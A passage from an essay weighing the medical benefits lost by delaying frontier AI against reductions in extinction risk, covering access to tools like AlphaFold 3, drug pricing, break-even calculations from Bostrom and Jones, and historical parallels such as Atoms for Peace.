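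Whether a field needs a frontier model may also depend on what kind of task is holding it back. *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?* (TsviBT, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what would happen to biology if AI capabilities levelled off. It suggests that AI might make some tasks 10 or 100 times as fast but help only a little with designing novel experiments or understanding concepts. A field that mostly needs the tasks AI speeds up can do a lot with existing models, but one short of new concepts may need a more capable model, and nobody can be sure that the next one would supply them.

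Pass-through therefore probably varies widely between fields. It is probably high in mathematics, because the models of 2026 solved problems that earlier ones could not, and a proof doesn't need a clinical trial. It is probably low for drugs already waiting for trial patients and funding. Alzheimer's disease is harder to judge. If the evidence scientists already have is enough to reveal its cause, a more capable model might find it, and a year's pause could make patients wait a full year longer for treatment. If finding the cause requires measurements that nobody has made, the same pause might delay treatment very little.

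## Who controls the tools and who receives the benefits

An early cure helps only the people who can get it. The distribution premise, that the public receives the gains, can fail at three points:

- Access to the tool: scientists may be unable to use the AI system.
- Ownership of the discovery: a company may control what the system helped to find.
- Price of the product: patients or their governments may be unable to pay for it.

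Who can use an AI model doesn't determine who benefits from the discoveries made with it. A company could find a drug using a secret model and sell the drug cheaply, and a free model could lead to a drug that few people can afford.

### From AlphaFold 2 to a secret model

DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 as well as the free database of predictions, and other scientists used the code in ways DeepMind had not. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* describes how they built websites that were easier to use, ran predictions in bulk and adapted the system to particular kinds of protein. A group led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University made a version that anyone could retrain and used it to study what the system had learned. Even when trained only on proteins with one common shape, the alpha helix, this version could roughly predict another, the beta sheet.

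DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in the journal Nature on 8 May 2024 without releasing its code. The model can predict how proteins interact with drugs. The companies offered a website instead of the code, but at first it limited users to ten requests a day and did not let them enter their own drug molecules. Other scientists therefore could not test how well the model predicted interactions with drugs, which was the claim that mattered most for medicine. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for Nature, had repeatedly asked for the code and never received it.

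More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest by the end of the month. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a journal endorsing results that nobody else could reproduce. *Nature* answered that private money pays for most research, much of which is never published in a journal, so it was worth working with companies to get some of it reviewed.

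The protest worked, at least for universities. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that after 500 people had signed, the developers said they would release the model for academic use within six months, and that they did so on 11 November. Anyone can now download the code for non-commercial use, but to run the model, scientists also need its trained parameters, the numbers it learned from data. Google grants access to these at its "sole discretion", according to its *AlphaFold 3* request form.

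Isomorphic controls commercial access to AlphaFold 3, according to *DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 enhances 3D biomolecular modeling*. It is using the technology to develop drugs, both on its own and with large drug companies, and Hassabis told Fortune in February 2026 that it had about 17 programmes under way. The same month, Isomorphic announced a more powerful system, IsoDDE, which it kept entirely to itself. Its 27-page technical report gives results but little information on how to achieve them. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called IsoDDE an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4" but added that outsiders knew nothing of the details.

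| System | Published method | Who can use it | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Full code | Anyone | Allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code after six months | Anyone for the website; approved academics for the parameters | Isomorphic and its partners |
| IsoDDE | Results only | Isomorphic and its partners | Isomorphic and its partners |

Each system is more useful for designing drugs and less open than the one before. Like Isomorphic, Chai Discovery, Nabla Bio and Iambic have each kept a recent drug-design model private, according to Patsnap.

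Competition from open models has undone some of the damage. In 2025, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2, an open model that also estimates how tightly a drug binds to a protein. OpenFold3, an open alternative to AlphaFold 3, followed that October. According to Scientific American, models of this kind have come close to matching AlphaFold 3. So a drug company without a deal with Isomorphic had to wait perhaps a year or two for something similar. That delay was a real loss, but it did not give Isomorphic a lasting monopoly.

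IsoDDE may be harder to copy than AlphaFold 3. The AlphaFold 3 paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program in plain steps, which AlQuraishi's group used to start building their own version. Isomorphic has published nothing like that for IsoDDE. Gabriele Corso, who helped create Boltz-2, still thinks rivals can catch up using public data. If he is wrong, and IsoDDE's advantage comes from private data or enormous computing power, universities will struggle to match it.

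### Protecting the public or protecting revenue

Developers have a good reason not to give everyone their best biology models. A system that helps a scientist design a vaccine might help someone else make a virus more dangerous, and nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. An open release could therefore harm the same public that is supposed to benefit from faster science.

But biosecurity does little to explain the limits on AlphaFold 3. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, listed it among the factors the journal considers when authors withhold code. John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the added risk. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never explicitly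 gave biosecurity as its reason. The company had said that the website balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Commercial interests explain a ban on commercial use much better than biosecurity does, since a drug company is no more likely than a university to build a biological weapon.

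OpenAI's rules for GPT-Rosalind, its model for biologists, are more about safety. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading papers and planning experiments, and uses an older model with stricter monitoring. Research includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which is limited to a small set of approved organisations. OpenAI checks that each applicant does legitimate research and has controls against misuse. Drug companies can qualify, so the checks do not reserve the model for a business OpenAI owns in the way that the AlphaFold 3 terms do for Isomorphic.

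Other GPT-Rosalind rules serve commercial purposes, or both commercial and safety purposes. Approved organisations may not build the model into products for outside customers. This prevents unvetted people from using it through another company's app, but also prevents other companies from reselling it. OpenAI offers free places to laboratories at American universities, while a laboratory at the University of Nairobi would have to apply through a business agreement and pay. If OpenAI considers such a laboratory safe enough to be a customer, biosecurity can't be the reason for excluding it from the free offer.

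OpenAI has shown that it can vet users without charging them. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a scheme in which the company pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build defences against biological threats. OpenAI could also pay for vetted scientists in poorer countries to use it for work on tuberculosis or malaria, without weakening any safeguard.

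A free licence can still leave scientists dependent on the company that grants it. AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind system, predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Under the *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, Google DeepMind charges no royalty but can revoke the licence. It could use that power to stop a dangerous user, or just as easily to end free access if Google later wanted to sell the model.

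### Who owns what the AI helps to find

OpenAI has considered taking a share of its customers' discoveries. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery, licensing and agreements over intellectual property "will share in the value created". For example, she said on OpenAI's podcast that if a customer used OpenAI's technology to find a successful drug, OpenAI would get "a licensed portion of all its sales" (quoted in 1001rss, *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints*).

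Scientists and entrepreneurs worried that OpenAI would claim their work. Kevin Weil, who then ran the company's science group, replied that Friar meant possible partnerships with large organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that he said any such deal would be a special agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. He also said that OpenAI was not doing this "today", which describes its practice in January 2026 but doesn't commit the company to keeping it.

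A royalty of this kind might not make a drug much more expensive. If OpenAI took 5 per cent of the revenue from a drug with sales of $2 billion a year, it would receive $100 million, mostly out of the drug company's profit. Pills are usually cheap to make, so the royalty would hardly change the most profitable price. The bigger concern is that an AI developer paid this way would have a financial reason to oppose cheap generic versions. Friar said that the arrangement would be "great alignment for us with our customer", but the customer is the drug company, which earns more when it can charge patients and insurers more.

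The Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for AI in science, has written terms on ownership. Its executive order, published in the Federal Register, told the Department of Energy to set clear policies on patents and trade secrets, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments, and to structure partnerships to "maximize public benefit". The department published model contracts on 2 July 2026, but their details may change in negotiation.

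Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a company or university can keep worldwide ownership of what it invents with public money. The government gets a free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. Products based on the invention must be made mostly in the United States unless the owner shows that this isn't commercially feasible. An owner who breaks this rule can lose the patent.

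Project data can follow open or proprietary terms. Under the open terms, the government can use and share everything the project delivers, and the department encourages researchers to publish. Under the proprietary terms, researchers can keep the models and curated data they produce confidential for a number of years. At one national laboratory, Fermilab, the *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) allows up to five years unless the department approves more. For two years after a proprietary project ends, its owners also need permission to share unpublished data or inventions with foreign-controlled organisations, unless they give everyone a free licence.

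The contracts have one protection that could matter to patients. The department keeps march-in rights, which let it make the owner of an invention license it to somebody else if the owner fails to develop it or does not reasonably meet "health or safety needs". Congress created this power in 1980, and no agency used it in the next four decades. The National Institutes of Health turned down several petitions to march in over high drug prices. On that record, American taxpayers could help pay for a discovery and have little say over its price.

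### How gains spread from private owners

People other than the owners can benefit from privately owned tools. Buyers gain when they pay less for a product than they would have been willing to pay, and economists call this difference consumer surplus. Someone who would have paid $10,000 for a treatment but pays $500 gains $9,500, even if the seller also makes a large profit. Competition usually increases this surplus by lowering prices, and patents eventually expire, which lets any manufacturer make the product.

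In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations from 1948 to 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers. He reasoned that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gains at first and that competitors erode this share by about 20 per cent a year.

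A simple formula shows how those numbers fit together. If an innovation produces the same total gain every year, the innovator's share over its whole life is

Share = a × r / (r + d)

where a is the share the innovator keeps at first, d is the yearly rate at which it erodes, and r is the discount rate, which makes later gains count for less. With a at 7 per cent, d at 20 per cent and r at 9 per cent, the share is about 2.2 per cent.

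Nordhaus's figure is an average over many industries in which rivals could copy a good idea within a few years. AI might be different because few companies can afford to train frontier models. Wankowicz and colleagues warned that the cost of training was already putting research out of universities' reach. In the Taipei Times, Parmy Olson predicted that a company that reached AGI would probably raise prices and share less information. Suppose a few suppliers kept 30 per cent of the gains at first and lost only 5 per cent of that share a year. With the same discount rate, they would keep about 19 per cent of the gains overall, nearly nine times Nordhaus's estimate.

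Even then, four-fifths of the gains would go to other people. Evidence from patented drugs, whose sellers have unusual power over prices, also gives the optimists some support. Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated in 2006 that the companies behind HIV drugs had captured only about 5 per cent of the drugs' value, and that most of the benefit went to patients who lived longer. A developer's large profits therefore do not show that the public gained little.

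But even when innovators keep only a small share of the benefits, the rest can be divided very unequally. These estimates measure benefits largely by what people would pay for them. A patient who can't afford a drug adds almost nothing to the total, so the total barely changes if millions of poor patients go without it. HIV patients in rich countries had effective drug combinations from 1996, while most of those in Africa waited years for them.

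Patents also limit what faster trials can do for people who depend on generic drugs. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the date of filing, however long the trials take. Suppose a company files in 2028. If trials and approval take ten years, it can sell the drug without generic competition from 2038 to 2048. If AI cuts those ten years to three, sales start in 2031, but the patent still expires in 2048. Patients who can pay get the drug seven years sooner, while those who have to wait for a generic may get it no sooner. Some countries extend patents to make up for slow trials, so a faster drug might lose its extension and become generic a little earlier in those countries. Faster discovery, by contrast, helps both groups because the company can file sooner.

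### An $84,000 cure

Sofosbuvir, an antiviral drug from Gilead Sciences, cures most people with hepatitis C when they take it with other medicines. When American regulators approved it in December 2013, Gilead charged $84,000 for a 12-week course, or $1,000 a pill. Andrew Hill and colleagues estimated in 2014 that a course would cost $68 to $136 to manufacture on a large scale.

The price of sofosbuvir kept it from many hepatitis C patients, even in the United States. A Senate investigation found in 2015 that Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans, had spent more than $1 billion on the drug in a year and treated fewer than 2.4 per cent of its members with the disease.

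Gilead did offer lower prices abroad. It charged Egypt about $900 a course, and in September 2014 it licensed Indian manufacturers to sell generic versions in 91 developing countries. But the licence left out many middle-income countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. Gilead added both in August 2017, and the next month Malaysia authorised generic versions without the company's consent. By then, Malaysian patients had waited more than three and a half years for an affordable version of a drug Americans already had. If AI had helped Gilead find the drug three years earlier, a wait that long would have cancelled the gain for them.

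The drug's price in much of the world fell to about 1 per cent of the American price long before the patents were due to expire. A mixture of licences, competition and pressure from governments brought it down, and none of these came automatically with the discovery. Egypt, where local companies made their own versions, went on to treat more than four million people. But only about 20 per cent of people with chronic hepatitis C worldwide had been treated by the end of 2022, according to the World Health Organization's *Global Hepatitis Report* (2024). Lower prices alone can't help people who don't know they are infected, and only about 36 per cent had been diagnosed.

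### What would bind a developer

A developer that wanted its promise to cover distribution could commit itself to some or all of the following:

- Open release. It would name the model or dataset, the date and the licence. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, it could promise free access for vetted scientists instead.
- Price terms. It would cap the price of resulting treatments in poorer countries, or license generic manufacturers to supply them.
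- Shared royalties. It would pay a fixed part of its income from discoveries to public research or to a fund that buys treatments.

Someone outside the company would also need the power to enforce each commitment. A contract can provide that power. Under contract with Gilead, the Indian manufacturers paid a 7 per cent royalty and could keep selling cheaply even if Gilead's executives later changed their minds.

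No developer has attached terms like these to its promise to cure diseases. Google DeepMind came closest on access to tools. It set a date for the academic release of AlphaFold 3 and met it, but this was a public statement made under pressure, and it left commercial use to Isomorphic. The OpenAI Foundation's large stake in OpenAI works somewhat like a shared royalty, since a non-profit would receive part of any wealth the company creates. The Foundation is also funding open medical data. Neither arrangement limits what a patient would pay for a drug found with OpenAI's models.

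Isomorphic could act most directly because it is developing its own drugs and could publish its price terms before the first one reaches the market. OpenAI would need its customers' agreement, but if it can negotiate a share of a drug's sales, it could also negotiate a licence for generic manufacturers in poorer countries.

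## What delay costs and what it may save

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If frontier AI would lead to cures that prevent many of these deaths, then people would also die if it were delayed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

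Even people who think AI is dangerous can accept the argument that delay causes deaths, because it only requires weighing those deaths against the ones delay may prevent. If a pause moved a cure for Alzheimer's disease from 2036 to 2037, the people who died of the disease in between would be victims of the pause, although nobody could identify them. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 podcast interview, John Collison asked whether the big risk was that bad regulation would slow AI and people would miss out on its benefits. Amodei, who has lost relatives to diseases that later became curable, said he understood the stakes.

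### The break-even point for people now alive

The simplest way to weigh the two sides is to compare expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year. Let f be the fraction of those deaths that the promised science would prevent, d the delay to frontier development in years, and k the pass-through, the share of that delay which reaches patients. A delay then costs 60 × f × d × k million lives. There are 8.2 billion people, or 8,200 million, so lowering the probability of extinction by x saves 8,200 × x million lives on average. The two sides are equal when

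x = 60fdk / 8,200

Suppose the science would prevent half of all deaths, and a one-year delay to it means patients benefit a full year later. The delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that the science would have prevented. It would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.63. If only a fifth of the delay reaches patients, it would lead to 6 million deaths, and a reduction of about 0.07 points would offset them.

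Thirty million deaths would be among the worst disasters in history, but the break-even point is still low because extinction would kill more than 270 times as many people. The same calculation applies to smaller catastrophes if x is the expected share of humanity that AI kills. It counts only deaths, so it ignores the illness and poverty that AI might relieve and the harm it might do to survivors.

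It also counts every death equally, although most people who die of disease are old. Suppose a cure gives the average patient another 15 years, while extinction takes 40 years from the average person. Counting life-years instead of deaths then lowers the break-even point for a one-year delay from 0.37 points to 0.14. If the science also stopped ageing, each patient it saved might gain centuries, but extinction would take the same centuries from everyone else, so the break-even point would return to roughly 0.37.

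### Counting people who do not exist yet

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by taking longer to settle other star systems. He assumed that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that each could support about 10^10 people. Humanity then loses more than 10^13 potential lives for every second of delay. If civilisations ran simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 potential lives a second.

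Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to strongly favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses only a tiny share of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same calculation, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

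That conclusion follows for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, whoever lives them. Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view, on which what matters is what happens to people who exist or will exist anyway, and it is no loss if a happy person is never born. On this view, humanity's eventual survival and flourishing isn't enough, because the people alive now may die before they can benefit. Their risk of dying of old age has to be weighed against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom did not say where the balance lay in 2003, but he tried to calculate it in a 2026 paper.

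### Bostrom's risky operation

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery that might kill the patient at once, but without which the patient will soon die.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never doing so. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

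(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent, but that threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

A one-year pause doesn't mean giving up 1,400 years, however, so neither figure is an argument against one. Bostrom's second model deals with timing. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it comes. The best time to wait is

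t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. When the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, the bracket comes to 1.07, and the best wait is about eight months. The table gives some of his other results.

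| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done. It is often short when safety barely improves, too, because waiting achieves little. The results also depend on how people value future years. If they discount those years by 3 per cent annually, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero.

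The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. But the table also supports delay under some assumptions. If the risk is 50 per cent and safety work can cut it by between a tenth and a half each year, the table gives a wait of about four to nine years.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but at that rate about 200 million people die in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people now alive will die decades from now. If safety improves by a tenth a year, using the actual death rate of about 0.7 per cent lowers the risk above which a short wait is worthwhile from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

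Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI and then pause before deploying it widely. During the pause, safety researchers could test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it in their work. He expects safety research to progress fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause and to continue at a good pace for about another year. His models therefore often favour a pause of months or a few years, and in many of them it is best to speed up beforehand.

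This plan requires developers to be able to stop just when the system is most valuable and the race is closest. Bostrom acknowledges that fierce competition leaves less room for such a pause. Having the means to slow down ready in advance, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked, would make his plan more practical.

In his models, delaying AGI also does less harm if other medical advances help people live longer. He writes that if people became confident that such advances would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI 50 years from now, because most people could expect to live to see it. He thinks big falls in mortality are unlikely to come quickly, partly because clinical trials are slow. But specialised AI models, better data and faster trials would all help, so anyone who wants to slow frontier AI has a good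 reason to fund them.

The moral assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that future people count for nothing, is easier to dispute than the paper's mathematics. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. The reader argued that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, though there is little wrong with it on a strict person-affecting view. Another reader replied that people act as if they care much more about living relatives than distant descendants, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom said that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered and was examining one part of a more complicated ethics. His results are therefore best read as the case for speed under that assumption.

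### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, approaches the question as an economist. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but also brings a yearly chance of extinction. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g / δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they each consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

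If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, so society should use AI until v(c) reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in which each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, people would run AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, they would stop after four and a half years and accept a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5, and society shouldn't start using AI at all.

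Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment of adoption. It also lets AI halve the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

| Risk aversion | AI speeds up growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
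| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they are the same kind of good as survival. An extra century of life doesn't lose value the way extra money does for someone already rich. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of the death rate, so when AI halves mortality, the total discount falls from 2 per cent to 1.5. That alone makes the future a third more valuable, and people would accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction to get it. Faster growth adds only the last few percentage points of acceptable risk in the bottom two rows.

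If Jones is right, and people are at least as risk-averse as in those two rows, the prospect of wealth justifies very little danger. A developer who wants to defend a large risk would therefore have to rely on the promise of medical advances.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations makes society more cautious, as in *Astronomical Waste*, if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI does lengthen lives, the same weighting leads society to accept risks above 90 per cent, because every later generation would also live longer. But his model, like Bostrom's first one, assumes that society must adopt AI now or do without it forever. If future generations can still have the longer lives after a short delay, most of the reason for taking the risk disappears.

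Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out safety progress during a pause, and that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include this progress. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025 and found that pausing first is the best choice in some cases.

### Nobody knows the probabilities

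Nobody can put a reliable number on the chance that AI causes extinction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts it at about 50 per cent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says it is more than 10 per cent within a decade, and others think it is negligible. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he rejects the picture of a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says the right choices could make the risk very small.

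The break-even calculation depends only on how much a delay would change the risk, so part of this objection doesn't apply to it. The table shows how much of the original risk a one-year delay would have to remove to break even if the science would prevent half of all deaths.

| Risk without the delay | Share to remove if pass-through is 100% | Share to remove if pass-through is 20% |
|---|---|---|
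| 50% | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 7% |
| 0.1% | Impossible | 73% |

People who disagree about whether the risk is 10 or 50 per cent can therefore agree on a year's delay if they think it would reduce the risk a little. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should oppose the delay unless pass-through is low.

The change in risk is just as hard to measure, though. Bostrom models a developer that doesn't know at first whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or something in between, and that tests its system repeatedly as it gets safer. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This is sensible advice when the numbers are unknown, but the tests he imagines usually can't tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, so they couldn't detect an improvement of 0.37 percentage points. The case for a particular delay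 therefore has to rest on what researchers would do with the time.

### Delay may not make AI safer

A pause could also make AI more dangerous, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this might happen. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends. Pausing too early could leave people unwilling to pause again when they need to. If a one-year delay raised the probability of extinction by half a percentage point, it would add 41 million expected deaths to the 30 million caused by late cures.

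Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A ten-year delay with full pass-through would lead to about 300 million deaths, so it would break even if it lowered the risk by roughly 3.7 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile for someone who shares Irving's estimate and believes that ten years would be enough, but not for someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent, because it could lower that risk by at most two points.

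The best answer to both problems is to say what the delay is for. A pause could plausibly lower risk if it gives researchers access to a finished system, computing power for alignment work and a test the system must pass before release. If the same people just do the same work for longer, the pause may have little effect, and Bostrom is right that it could use up the public's patience.

### A rival may not delay

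If one country stops and another carries on, the world may face the same danger from a developer that takes less care.

This is a serious objection to a unilateral pause, but it also weakens the claim that such a pause would lead to many deaths. If a Chinese laboratory would build the same system a few months later, the cures would also arrive a few months later, provided that China shared them, so the pause would delay them by much less than its own length. An opponent of the pause therefore can't easily argue both that it would be futile because rivals would carry on and that it would delay cures by its full length.

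A leader can still use part of its lead to pause. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In early 2026 he thought any such lead was only a few months. Lifland therefore wants an agreement with China. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Bostrom also thinks two closely matched countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Such a deal would lower the risk far more than a pause by one country. It would also have a higher pass-through, so the break-even sum would matter more.

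### Nobody asked the patients

Another reader of Bostrom's paper objected that his analysis leaves out the preferences of the patient, who can refuse an operation, and gives the decision to a social planner adding up life-years. The reader wrote that ordinary people also want things that life-years don't measure, such as a good life for their children or a world they can understand.

Bostrom replied that a doctor can work out the odds and still let the patient decide, which is a fair defence of doing the calculation. The more serious problem with the surgery comparison is that it treats humanity as one patient. By Bostrom's own account, people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. An 80-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a 20 per cent risk of death for a chance of a cure, but a healthy child who could have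 waited would face the same risk.

The people who decide whether to deploy AGI may not weigh the risks as humanity as a whole would. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a few per cent risk of extinction could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk, because they ignore what extinction would take from later generations.

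Defenders of speed can answer that nobody asked dying patients whether they would accept a pause either. This is true, and requiring everyone's consent would rule out every policy. Still, most people see a difference between exposing someone to a new danger and failing to speed up a rescue. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. The objection about consent is strongest when a few companies make the decision by themselves. It doesn't settle how fast AI should be developed, since a well-informed public might vote to take the risk. The 2025 appeal to prohibit superintelligence tried to address consent by making strong public support a condition of lifting the ban.

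### Extinction cannot be undone

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that too much restraint does far less harm than too little, because governments can end a mistaken pause but nobody can reverse extinction. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters say.

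The break-even calculation already counts the people who would die during a pause, and ending the pause would not bring them back. A stronger objection to a pause is that it might not end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI depends on a wave of investment and that a pause would probably frighten investors away for a long time. Bostrom adds that each generation of leaders might have its own reasons to delay the launch.

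Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can outweigh its safety benefit. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point but has a 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent. If superintelligence would give people 1,400 more years of life instead of 40, the pause saves 14 years of expected life per person and loses about 27. If it would give them only 60, the pause saves 0.6 years and loses 0.4. The risk of a permanent halt is therefore a strong argument against a pause for those who expect AI to end ageing, and a much weaker one for those who expect only good treatments for cancer.

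A 60-year halt would be almost as bad as a permanent one for people alive today, but it would hardly matter for humanity's long future, provided that it ended. It probably would end, since AI research recovered from long funding slumps in the 1970s and late 1980s, and wolajacy accepts that computer chips would keep improving. Governments could also reduce the risk of a permanent halt by giving any pause an end date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. A government could easily have written the pause proposed in the 2023 letter that way, but the open-ended ban proposed in the 2025 appeal is more exposed to the objection that it might never end.

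## Earlier technologies defended by scientific promise

Any argument about what people lose by delaying a technology needs forecasts of its benefits and possible harms. With older technologies, people can compare those forecasts with what happened. Defenders of nuclear energy, genetic engineering and experiments on dangerous viruses promised medical or economic benefits, while critics wanted to stop or slow the work.

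### Atoms for Peace and cheap electricity

In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower said that the American stockpile of atomic weapons had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for agriculture, medicine and electricity generation. He said he wanted to hasten the day when fear of the atom would begin to disappear, and he expected the plan to begin reducing the destructive power of the world's stockpiles (Eisenhower, 1953).

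The stockpiles grew instead, with the American one rising from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, according to Barletta (2001) in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*. He argues that the campaign drew attention away from this build-up, and quotes a secret 1955 report that credited it with doing so. According to the report, nuclear power was also not very urgent, because conventional fuels would be adequate for many years. Still, the United States did follow through on its offer of help, signing 22 nuclear cooperation agreements by 1958 and helping other countries pay for research reactors.

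In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made a bolder promise, telling a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", would know famine only from history books and would live far longer, "as disease yields and man comes to understand what causes him to age". Defenders of the industry later said he meant fusion, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* finds no evidence of this in his papers. Strauss said he was speaking for himself. The power companies disliked the phrase, and the president of one called it a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The objection resembles the one about AI and clinical trials, that making one stage almost free does little if most of the cost is in other stages.

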